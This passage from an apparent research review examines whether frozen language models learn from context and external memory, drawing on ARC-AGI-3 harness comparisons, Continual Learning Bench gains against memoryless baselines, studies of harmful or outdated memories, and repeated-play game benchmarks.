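The ten models in the original CL-bench study date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer models don't always do better on CL-bench, since GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, below its predecessor GPT-5.1. More time to reason raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Still, scores from 2025 can't establish how well a frozen model in late 2026 learns from a document, or how well any frozen model ever could.

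### Retention and practice

All of these tests keep the examples or documents in the prompt while the model answers. De Wynter sets aside theories of learning that require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it after any length of time, because in-context learning does not do this. The tests are therefore evidence about whether a frozen model can learn at all, but not about whether it can keep what it learns.

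The tasks also don't require a model to find information. Dou and colleagues put everything it needs into its context so that a failed search can't be mistaken for a failure to learn. The database agent, by contrast, has to discover for itself that electronics prices are in cents. About half of the tasks build on earlier ones, but the sequences are short, and the researchers leave for future work how models revise and combine what they learn over long interactions.

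A system that improves after its own attempts needs different checks. LEGO-Prover, for example, is meant to get better at mathematics by saving lemmas, small proved results that it can reuse in later proofs. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (2026) found no case of the system directly reusing a lemma it had learned, and found evidence against its adapting old lemmas to new problems. The paper also warns that the apparent gains of such systems often vanish or reverse once researchers account for the computation the systems use. Before crediting practice with an improvement, researchers need to give the comparison system the same amount of computation and check that the improved system uses what it saved.

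## ARC-AGI-3: the same model with and without its earlier reasoning

Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games get no rules or stated goal, so they have to find out how each game works by playing. The games make it easier to tell whether practice helps a frozen model. ARC Prize and OpenAI have each run one model twice on the same games, changing how much of its earlier play it could use.

### A game without instructions

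In the games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action at a time, which can be one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and assumed only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first encounter. Most games take people a few minutes.

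One game, called `ar25`, is about reflections. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traces how Anthropic's Opus 4.7 played it:

1. By its fourth action, Opus had worked out that movements were mirrored.
2. It used this rule to finish the first level.
3. The second level added something new, because the player could now move the axis of the mirror. Opus discovered this at action 227.
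4. A player who combined the two rules could have planned where a piece and its reflection would end up. Opus instead began to act on rules that didn't exist, about punching holes and needing a flip.

Opus scored 0.15% on the game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also noticed the mirror effect, but it kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing and compared it with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

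An agent can also finish a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of another game, `ka59`, in 37 actions, although it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push things and match shapes, and it never recovered from its mistake. A series of levels is therefore a better test of understanding than a single level, because a wrong rule that works once will usually fail later.

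### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize scores agents by how few actions they need. If an agent finishes a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above the human level. The baseline comes from a fairly good first-time player, for example the third-best if four or five people finished the level. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Reasoning and writing notes don't count as actions.

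This makes forgetting expensive. Suppose every level of a five-level game has a baseline of 20 actions, and an agent spends 20 extra actions whenever it has to work out the rules from nothing. If it remembers the rules after the first level, it scores $(20/40)^2 = 0.25$ there and 1 on each of the others, so its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.25 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5}{15} = 0.95.$$

If the agent forgets the rules after every level, it scores 0.25 on each of the five levels and for the game overall. It is equally good at working out rules in both cases, so the whole difference in score comes from memory.

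### What the harness threw away

ARC Prize made 135 games. It published 25, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps 55 fully private for its competition. Scores on different sets aren't comparable. ARC Prize's paper introducing the benchmark describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

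When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. That was still puzzlingly low for a model that had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's staff examined Sol's attempts and concluded that much of its confusion came from two problems with the harness, which they describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The first was that Sol writes private reasoning before each reply, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past actions and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each action.

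The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the context exceeded 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the context could hold no more than 42 grids. If Opus played `ar25` under the same limit, its discovery of the mirror would have dropped out of the context long before action 227, unless Opus kept repeating the rule in its notes.

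OpenAI then reran Sol on the public games with two changes. The harness kept Sol's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it replaced older material with a summary (compaction) instead of dropping it (truncation). Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games.

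Because the formula squares efficiency, Sol's score could triple without its efficiency tripling. An agent that finished every level with about 2.7 times the baseline number of actions would score 13.3%, and one that used about 1.6 times the baseline would score 38.3%. Some of Sol's actual gain came from finishing more levels.

Both runs used the same games and the same weights $\theta$. Only the context $c$ changed, so Sol's improvement came from its context. More computation probably doesn't explain the improvement, since Sol wrote far less in the better run. The simplest explanation is that in the worse run, Sol was working out useful things about each game and then losing them.

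OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. Some of Sol's trouble may have come from that rather than from the missing information. The two runs also differed both in whether earlier reasoning was kept and in whether compaction was used, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the gain. Sol had some memory even in the worse run, so the comparison measures the value of better memory rather than the value of having any memory at all.

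### GPT-6 Astra with notes and with its reasoning

In September, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison itself, on the semi-private games, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep during a game. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies:

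| Reasoning effort | Score, notes only | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, notes only | Cost, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Compared with keeping only notes, preserving the model's reasoning added 36 percentage points to its score at max effort, 45 at high effort and 60 at medium effort. It also made the runs cheaper. News reports usually compare the best score with notes only (62.7%) to the best with reasoning preserved (99.9%), but these scores come from different levels of effort.

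With notes only, Astra scored 24 points higher at max effort than at medium effort. With its reasoning preserved, the level of effort hardly mattered, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement. One plausible reason effort mattered more with notes only is that the agent had to reconstruct its understanding of the game before each action, and extra reasoning helped it do so. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so differences of about a point between the scores with reasoning preserved mean little.

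An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score 62.7%, so Astra's score of 62.7% doesn't necessarily mean that it failed at more than a third of the games. Buntz (2026), in the trade magazine *Research & Development World*, reports that with its reasoning preserved, Astra at max effort averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person.

Newer models show the same pattern. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the year's results, which ARC Prize released on December 4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The best score with the Standard harness was 81.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Models that rely on notes can therefore score well, but some do much better than others. A note helps only if the model recognised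 when writing it that it would need the information later.

### Rules, programs and files

ARC Prize's staff found that Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic world model, a description of the game's objects and rules from which it could predict what an action would do. It expressed the mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning its actions.

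In the public game `cd82`, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. By its sixth action, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key rotated the container and another applied the paint. It never combined these facts into the rule it needed, which was to turn the container to match the pattern before dipping it, and it scored zero. Such a rule fits on one line, and a player who has it can do without the grids that support it, each of which takes up thousands of characters.

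Astra's rules are also evidence about whether models learn from their context or only recognise tasks they already know. Rotation and reflection were surely familiar to Astra from its training. But the designers built each game to differ from existing ones and kept the semi-private games out of public view, so Astra had to discover how each game combined these familiar ideas. Discovering this looks much more like learning a task than following flipped labels does.

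Other agents write their rules as programs. The system in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) gave each of the 25 public games to a separate agent with a memory it could write to. In 22 of the games, the agent saved executable code that modelled the game, about 4,400 lines in all. The advantage of a program over a written rule is that the agent can run it on past actions and check whether it predicts the grids that followed. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. It started a new agent with an empty workspace for every attempt and allowed it only one exposure to the game, so no program could carry over from an earlier attempt.

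The ARC Prize competition tests how well such methods work with limited resources. Entries run on hidden games on the contest site Kaggle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limits as one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access, so entrants can't use Astra or any other model that runs on its developer's servers.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights that had to be compressed to fit. An agent formed a hypothesis about a game's rules, tested it with a short batch of actions and saved the result. Its files held confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts. When one context window filled up, the agent could continue in a new one by reading the files. Saving the ruled-out hypotheses is useful because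 an agent that forgets them may use up actions testing them again.

One submission switched after six hours to a different set of weights, which had been trained beforehand with reinforcement learning. The entry did no training on the test games, so its agents learned each game only through context and files. The best submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices of design and training, so the files alone don't explain them. Still, the entry shows that a frozen model small enough to run on a single processor can learn much of what these games require.

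### Credit for the model or the harness

OpenAI presented Astra's 99.9% as a milestone toward AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same weights scored only 62.7% with the benchmark's own software. OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt praising both Astra's ability to solve new games and "how efficiently it learns".

Each side can cite a comparison in which mainly one thing changed. With ARC Prize's minimal harness, scores on the semi-private games rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% for Astra. Better models account for most of that rise. With Astra's weights fixed, preserving its reasoning added 36 to 60 points, depending on the level of effort. The two contributions depend on each other, since preserving wrong reasoning helps little. Opus 4.7 carried its mistaken idea about teleporting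 from the first level of `ka59` into the second, and a better memory would not have corrected it.

The Next Web's objection is strongest against using the scores to compare companies, because an adapter designed by one provider may suit its models better than a common harness would. It is weaker against the claim that Astra learned the games, because the adapter contains no information about any game and carries forward only what came from Astra's own play. Human testers also remember their thoughts from one action to the next. A person who had to play `ar25` from a written note, without remembering the reasoning behind it, would probably need more actions too.

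Harnesses built for particular games can help greatly in one game and not at all in another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses after studying three of the public games, then tried these harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, `tr87`, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, `bp35`, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize also released a "harness" that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the actions of human players, who had done all the learning.

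A harness should be judged by whether it supplies anything the player was supposed to find out. Retained reasoning and compaction don't, and developers use both for ordinary work such as programming. A replay of human actions supplies everything. Some harnesses fall in between. *Continual Harness* describes one that lets an agent edit its own skills, memory and helper agents. This is a general method, but its developers made three changes to it for ARC-AGI-3. One was to have the agent revise its harness whenever it lost a game or reached a new level. This gives the agent no information about the rules of any game, but it does build in some advice about when to stop and learn.

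Specialised engineering hasn't always helped. Tufa Labs won the competition's first interim prize with a light, generic harness that dropped the oldest messages to make room, as rolling truncation does. According to ARC Prize, the team reported that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-crafted tools made the results worse.

A simpler alternative is to keep the whole history outside the model and let the model search it. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's first-place paper award with a method in which the model uses code to search a complete record of what it saw and did. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, uses a related method called PRO-LONG, which retrieves only the relevant parts of an external log. It needed 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than specialised harnesses with similar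 scores. With methods like these, an agent depends less on good notes because it can go back for a detail that seemed unimportant at the time.

### Retention and transfer between games

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person minutes, and the score covers only the first encounter. An agent needs to remember the first level when it reaches the fifth, but it never has to return to a game a week later. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether playing one game makes an agent better at the next. The designers deliberately kept the games different, which makes it hard to rely on old answers but also leaves less that an agent could learn in one game and use in another. The games are also bounded and deterministic, unlike most work, and ARC Prize accepts that mastering them is not proof of AGI.

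The results are therefore good evidence that tasks like these require some learning after training, and that a frozen model can do that learning through its context. They provide no evidence on whether learning must persist across sessions.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tests persistence and transfer directly, mainly with the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle type has a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. An agent works through 200 puzzles of 25 types. A type can return, typically after about thirty puzzles, with a new grid, so a saved answer won't work. The agent receives a penalty for each wrong answer and for each example it requests. The researchers compare its total penalty with that of the same agent when they wipe its memory before every puzzle. Afterwards they test it on new puzzles of the 25 types and on 100 types it has never seen.

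GLM-5.3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, kept its own notes in an ordinary agent harness. The notes saved 12% of its spending on familiar types, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and nothing on unseen types. A much simpler system that stored the examples it had paid for and showed them again saved 44% on familiar types. When the researchers told GLM to check, save and reuse a program for each type, it saved 74% on familiar types but only 7% on unseen ones, and the 7% was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. GLM could therefore use its notes to keep a rule, but they did little to help it find new ones.

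Training did improve performance on unseen types. Lenton and colleagues trained a small set of weights added to another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate GLM's play, which saved 29% on those types. But Qwen learned partly by copying a stronger model that had expert guidance, not only from its own attempts. Both models are also much weaker than Astra, which might write notes that help more on unfamiliar puzzles.

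## Continual Learning Bench: comparing a model with its own memoryless copy

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 reflects both what a model learned during a game and how good it already was at that kind of game. Continual Learning Bench, the source of the database example, separates these by running each agent twice. In one run, the agent works through a series of related problems and can save any information from each one. In the other, called the stateless baseline, the researchers wipe its memory after every problem. Asawa and colleagues credit an agent with learning only if it does better with its memory than without.

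The benchmark has 301 problems in six series. Agents query the database, fix bugs in two Python projects, map radio transmitters, forecast furniture sales, estimate survival from a fictional disease, and play poker.

### Three conditions for a task

Researchers can't make such a test by stringing together problems from existing ones. In an August 2026 talk about the work of Asawa and colleagues, Parth Asawa gave the example of AIME, a mathematics competition. Solving its first problem hardly helps anyone with the second, so a model that didn't improve along the way might still be a good learner. The benchmark therefore sets three conditions for a task:

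- **Room to improve.** Agents should start well below the maximum score, because the task depends on facts that training couldn't have supplied.
- **Hidden structure that the problems share.** This could be the layout of a database or the habits of a poker opponent. Nobody tells the agent what it is.
- **Informative feedback.** Error messages, failed tests or scores have to reveal something that helps with later problems.

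Two or three experts reviewed each task, but some tasks fit the conditions better than others. In the survival task, the agent never receives its score and can only compare one medical study with another. Most systems did no better on this task with memory than without.

### Forty questions and a migration

An expert wrote the database task's 40 questions. The question about the number of verified electronics purchases is the eighth, so an agent with memory has already had seven questions to learn the database's layout, while its memoryless copy starts from scratch. A wrong answer scores zero, no matter how few queries the agent used.

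After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. Some changes are easy to notice, such as a renamed table, because queries that use the old name fail. The second column of electronics prices is harder to notice, because a query on the old column still runs and returns a believable but outdated price.

Always preferring the newest column doesn't work either, because the office products table gains a new column for verified purchases that is filled in for only 70% of rows. The researchers tell the agent that a migration has taken place and when an answer is wrong, but it has to work out which of its earlier conclusions are still true.

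### Gain and normalised gain

For problem $t$, let $r_t^{sf}$ be the agent's score when it keeps its history (the "stateful" run) and $r_t^{sl}$ its score when the researchers wipe its memory. Its gain on that problem is

$$g_t = r_t^{sf} - r_t^{sl}.$$

A hard problem lowers both scores, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. To combine tasks with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room the agent had to improve:

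$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{sf} - \bar{r}^{sl}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{sl}}.$$

Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, on a task with a maximum of 1.0. Its normalised gain is $0.15/0.60 = 25\%$. A stronger agent that went from 0.80 to 0.85 would also get 25%, although its score rose by only a third as much.

An agent can't achieve a normalised gain of 100% on the database task. To score the maximum of 1.0, it would have to answer every question correctly without running a query, but even someone who knew the database perfectly would usually need one query to count the purchases, which gives a score of 0.93. A gain of 25% therefore doesn't mean that the agent missed three-quarters of what it could have learned.

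A weak agent can also have a large gain. In the survival task, the system with the largest gain had the lowest score. It would have done better by reporting the study's overall average for every group of patients, but its gain was large because it did even worse without its notes. Asawa and colleagues therefore report the score and cost alongside the gain.

### Results for the models of spring 2026

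The researchers tested twelve combinations of model and memory. The simplest method keeps the full history in the context. With a notepad, the model rewrites its own notes at each turn. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after every problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, continues one long conversation and compacts it when necessary. These are the results for the two models that the researchers tried with several kinds of memory:

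| Model | Memory | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex (OpenAI's programming harness) | 14.6% | $27.20 |
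| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. The results for ACE support this most clearly, since it cost more than any other system and gained less than half as much as full history with the same model. Mem0, however, gained as much as full history. Their leaderboard gives slightly different figures and puts Mem0 ahead of full history, by 22.4% to 18.9%. It also shows Sonnet with full history tied with Claude Code at 24.1%.

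A safer conclusion is that adding a memory system doesn't reliably help. *SCLATE* (2026) reached the same conclusion after testing ten models with three harnesses, each using its built-in memory or an external memory system. No harness or memory system was best for every model.

The margins of error in the table are also too narrow. Each agent ran five times with memory (Codex only once), but its baseline ran only once. On the bug-fixing task, GPT-5.4's total score without memory ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 depending on the harness, a difference of 1.9 points, which is larger than most of the gains on that task.

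The average also hides large differences between tasks. The published totals give these normalised gains for the top system, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history:

| Task | Average score without memory | Average score with memory | Maximum | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture sales | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 71% |
| Database | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Radio transmitters | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 24% |
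| Bug fixing | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 23% |
| Survival estimates | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
| Poker | 2.6 | 2.8 | 9.49 | 3% |

The sales task accounts for almost half of the overall result. Without it, the average would be 16%. In that task, the agent sees only one store's sales for the past year at a time, and older data disappears unless the agent saves it. Much of the gain may therefore come from having more data to forecast from. The agent learned very little in poker, where it must infer an opponent's strategy from noisy evidence.

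*ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in sequence, but here too the gains varied widely by model and domain.

The success of full history is evidence of in-context learning but not of persistence across sessions, because everything stayed in one long context. The tasks also have at most 120 problems. Asawa said in his talk that people keep learning over hundreds or thousands of problems, and he wondered whether plain history would do worse at that length. The researchers didn't test any system that changed its weights. A study from Apple and UC San Diego later used the same comparison to test weight updates too.

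### Keeping old knowledge and absorbing new

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) explains why forgetting harms an agent that faces several kinds of task. If an update makes the agent worse at an earlier kind, its average performance stays lower until it relearns that kind.

Asawa and colleagues express the total gain as the sum of two parts. "Stability" is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent can draw only on its earlier experience. "Plasticity" is the gain on the remaining problems, where the agent can also learn from feedback about the new conditions.

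Sonnet with a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and full history adapted quickly. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full history, showed almost no stability, so they learned mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions and lost the benefit when those changed. However, the stability measure depends on very few problems. In the database task, only question 21 comes right after a change.

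Poker better illustrates what stability requires. For the first 20 hands, the opponent is a "calling station", which calls every bet and never bluffs. An aggressive opponent plays the next 30 hands, and then the calling station returns. An agent that remembers the calling station should immediately bet heavily on good hands, while one that has forgotten has to rediscover this opponent's weakness.

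The researchers often saw agents stick to mistaken early beliefs, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Asawa suggested that external notes could make this worse, because a model may be too confident in something it has already written down.

Agents could also overreact to new results. In the sales task, one agent let the latest result override everything it had seen before. It concluded that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. The next round, it concluded that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

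In the survival task, an agent failed to use relevant evidence that it already had. Its fifteenth study didn't record family history or cognitive tests, but the agent had seen data on both in earlier studies. It decided that the 28 patient groups defined by these variables belonged to some other study, and gave every group the same three survival estimates.

### Claude Fable 5 and later models

In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems. It had no entry for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, or for any later model.

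Lance Martin of Anthropic tried Fable 5 on the database task, with a folder for saving notes between sessions. AI Architecture Hub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5* summarises his account of good note-taking in five steps: record a failure, investigate its cause, check the diagnosis, extract a general rule, and use the rule later.

Sonnet 4.6 usually stopped at the first step. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough*, another summary, gives an example from Sonnet's notes, a guess that the right column might be `prc` instead of `prc_usd`. Opus 4.7 flagged doubts, such as whether prices were in cents, but its verification rate was only 7% to 33%. Fable 5 reached 73% in its best run, or 22 checks out of 30, and turned its findings into reusable rules. Letta's *Evaluating memory in production agents* similarly describes weaker models as merely logging a user's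 complaints, while Fable 5 draws a general lesson from them.

Checking a note before relying on it helps a model avoid entrenching a wrong belief, so newer models may well avoid some of the failures seen in the spring. But these observations describe the quality of notes and don't measure gain. AI Engineer's *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (2026), an account of a talk by Martin, reports that stronger models did better on the database task, though they might have done so even without notes.

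Anthropic has published a comparison that comes closer to measuring gain, using the card game Slay the Spire. Access to saved files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This suggests that the value of external memory depends heavily on the model using it, and that the results from spring 2026 understate what frozen models can now learn.

### When memory does harm

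Memory can make an agent perform worse than its memoryless copy. Across the twelve systems and six tasks, 16 of the 72 gains were negative, though some were too small to distinguish from zero. In one clear case, Sonnet 4.6 playing poker won a total of 317 big blinds (the game's larger compulsory bet) without memory but only 115 with a notepad. It did slightly better with its full history than with no memory, so the notes caused the harm rather than experience itself.

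Martin's talk includes a simpler example from Pokémon. Claude recorded its location incorrectly in a note, later relied on the note, and fell through a trapdoor. It fell in all five runs with the uncorrected memory. Anthropic then added a separate process, which it calls dreaming, to compare the notes with records of earlier sessions and revise them. With the corrected note, Claude avoided the trapdoor.

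Notes can also become wrong because the world changes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested this with a simulated agent that had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks. Partway through, they reversed which tool worked without telling the agent. During the reversal, its success rate depended on what it did with old memories:

| Memory | Success during the reversal |
|---|---|
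| None | 30.9% |
| Keeps every memory active | 21.0% |
| Replaces a memory only after a new success | 21.0% |
| Withdraws a memory once evidence contradicts it | 95.0% |

The third method failed because it kept choosing the old tool. It would switch only after another tool worked, but it had no reason to try one. The fourth method, TEPA, is the researchers' own. It stops using a memory after repeated failures but keeps it in an archive, so it can use the memory again if the world changes back.

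Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when old memories do more harm than good. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated memory, $\eta$ the probability that it then follows it, and $b$ the benefit of its memories that are still correct. Keeping everything is worse than having no memory if

$$\xi\eta > b.$$

Suppose that after the migration our database agent retrieves its old note about prices half the time and follows it in 80% of those cases. The note then makes 40% of the agent's answers to questions about prices wrong. The agent's other notes would have to raise its accuracy on these questions by more than 40 percentage points to compensate.

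The agent in the reversal test was a fixed program, not a language model. The test therefore shows how much outdated memories can harm an agent that relies on them, but a capable model might stop relying on them after a few failures. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answer questions about facts that had changed. It scored 58.3% when both old and new versions were available, and 89.0% when only the current ones were. TEPA's advantage disappeared on harder questions that required combining several facts, where it scored only 4%.

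A correct memory can still do harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents that learned skills while repairing code. It kept the skills the same and changed only which problems the agents could use them on. This change determined whether a skill that helped with one kind of repair raised or lowered overall performance.

### A general rule or an old answer

Many tests of memory only ask an agent to recall something. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is too weak, and that the proper test of a memory is whether it improves what the agent does later. It lists four gates that a memory has to pass. In the database example, they would be:

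1. **Preservation:** the note that electronics prices are in cents is still in storage.
2. **Access:** the agent finds the note when a question about prices comes in.
3. **Utilisation:** the agent converts the price.
4. **Effect:** the agent does better than it would have done without the note.

An agent can pass one gate and fail the next. The agent in the survival task had the relevant evidence but didn't use it, so it failed the third gate. Claude's note about its location in Pokémon passed the first three gates but failed the fourth. Comparing an agent with its memoryless copy tests the fourth gate directly, so it is much stronger evidence than a test of recall.

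But a positive gain doesn't show whether the agent discovered a rule or only remembered what it saw. In the radio task, the agent receives 90 scans and has to report every channel that transmitters use, including those currently silent. The full set of 13 channels never changes, so an agent can gain a great deal just by listing the channels it has seen. The memoryless copy can't keep such a list because it sees only the current scan.

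The database task has the same ambiguity. One agent might note that electronics prices are in cents. Another might note that units differ between product groups, so it should check a familiar product's price before comparing groups. Both notes would help with this database and could produce the same gain, but only the second would help with another company's data.

Much of what people learn at work is specific facts, so an agent that learns only facts can still be useful. But this limit matters for general intelligence, because stored answers don't help with new kinds of problem.

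In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) partly separate the possibilities by controlling the order of tasks. In their controlled sequences, later tasks can reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from earlier ones. They compare these with naive sequences, where there may be nothing to reuse. The tasks cover coding, research, and language understanding and reasoning.

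The naive sequences barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well the designs took in new experience. So if an agent doesn't improve on a naive sequence, that is only weak evidence that it can't learn, since there may have been little to learn. But a gain on a controlled sequence may overstate how much memory would help in ordinary work, where nobody has arranged for the tasks to fit together.

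A held-out test, which uses cases that played no part in the learning, is better at showing whether an agent has learned a general rule. Researchers could give the database agent its notes from all 40 questions, then ask both the agent and a memoryless copy the same questions about a new database with different tables but similar quirks. In games, they can test an agent against opponents it didn't meet in practice. When Shu and colleagues ran held-out tests, memory often brought only limited gains and sometimes made the agents worse.

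## Repeated play: invented games, chess, Go, Hex and NetHack

Games are useful for testing whether an agent learns from experience, because it can play the same game many times and researchers can score every attempt. Two systems from 2023 introduced ways for a model with frozen weights to carry experience from one attempt to the next. In Reflexion, the model wrote comments on each finished attempt and read them before the next one. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved programs instead. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, it added a program to its skill library only after running it to check that it worked.

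In October 2026, two studies measured how much newer models gain from repeated play. One used invented games with hidden rules, and the other used chess, Go, Hex and NetHack.

### Games with invented rules

An agent that gets better at a familiar game may have learned a rule by playing or only remembered one from its training. To make remembering a less likely explanation, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench* with rules that don't appear in existing games. Some of the rules contradict common sense. In SynergyCorp, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted but working hard doesn't, so a model that relied on what it had read about offices would do badly.

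The agent gets a goal and a list of possible actions, but no rules. In Poisoner, it serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts and refuses. Prior knowledge still helps, such as what "sour" means and how to test one thing at a time. But as in ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to play to find out which familiar ideas matter.

Ten of the games are identical in every episode (one complete play of the game). In the other ten, the visible setting changes but the rules stay the same. For instance, the king gets a new menu, so an agent can't succeed just by remembering that he liked the third dish.

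### Scores and learning gains

Agents play fifteen of the games for five episodes each and five harder ones for ten. A score of 100 is the best possible result, or an estimate of it. Li and colleagues define the learning gain as the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few. In a five-episode game they use the first two and last two episodes, so scores of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 give a gain of $65 - 25 = 40$. This gain compares an agent with its own earlier play, while the gain in Continual Learning Bench compares it with a memoryless copy.

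These are the results for three leading models using a coding harness called OpenCode. The peak score is the best score in each trial, averaged over three trials.

| Model | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain | Gain in fixed games | Gain in changing games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +25.6 | +19.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +28.7 | +18.2 |
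| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +26.7 | +23.4 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest scores and Qwen the largest gain, but the overall gains varied by about four points from trial to trial, so the differences in gain between models mean little.

Later episodes might simply have been easier. To check this, Li and colleagues tested three other models with a method that discarded everything at the end of each episode, and compared it with one that kept the full record:

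| Model | Gain with nothing carried over | Gain with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.3 | +16.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.1 | +5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 | +11.4 |

The models improved only when they could use their earlier episodes. The researchers didn't run this check on Opus 5.5, Astra or Qwen, but those models played the same versions of the games, so easier late episodes are unlikely to explain their gains either.

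Peak scores are much weaker evidence of learning. Even with nothing carried over between attempts, Opus 5 had a peak score of 53.4 and an average of 36.6, because some attempts go better than others by chance.

### Learning a rule and overlearning one

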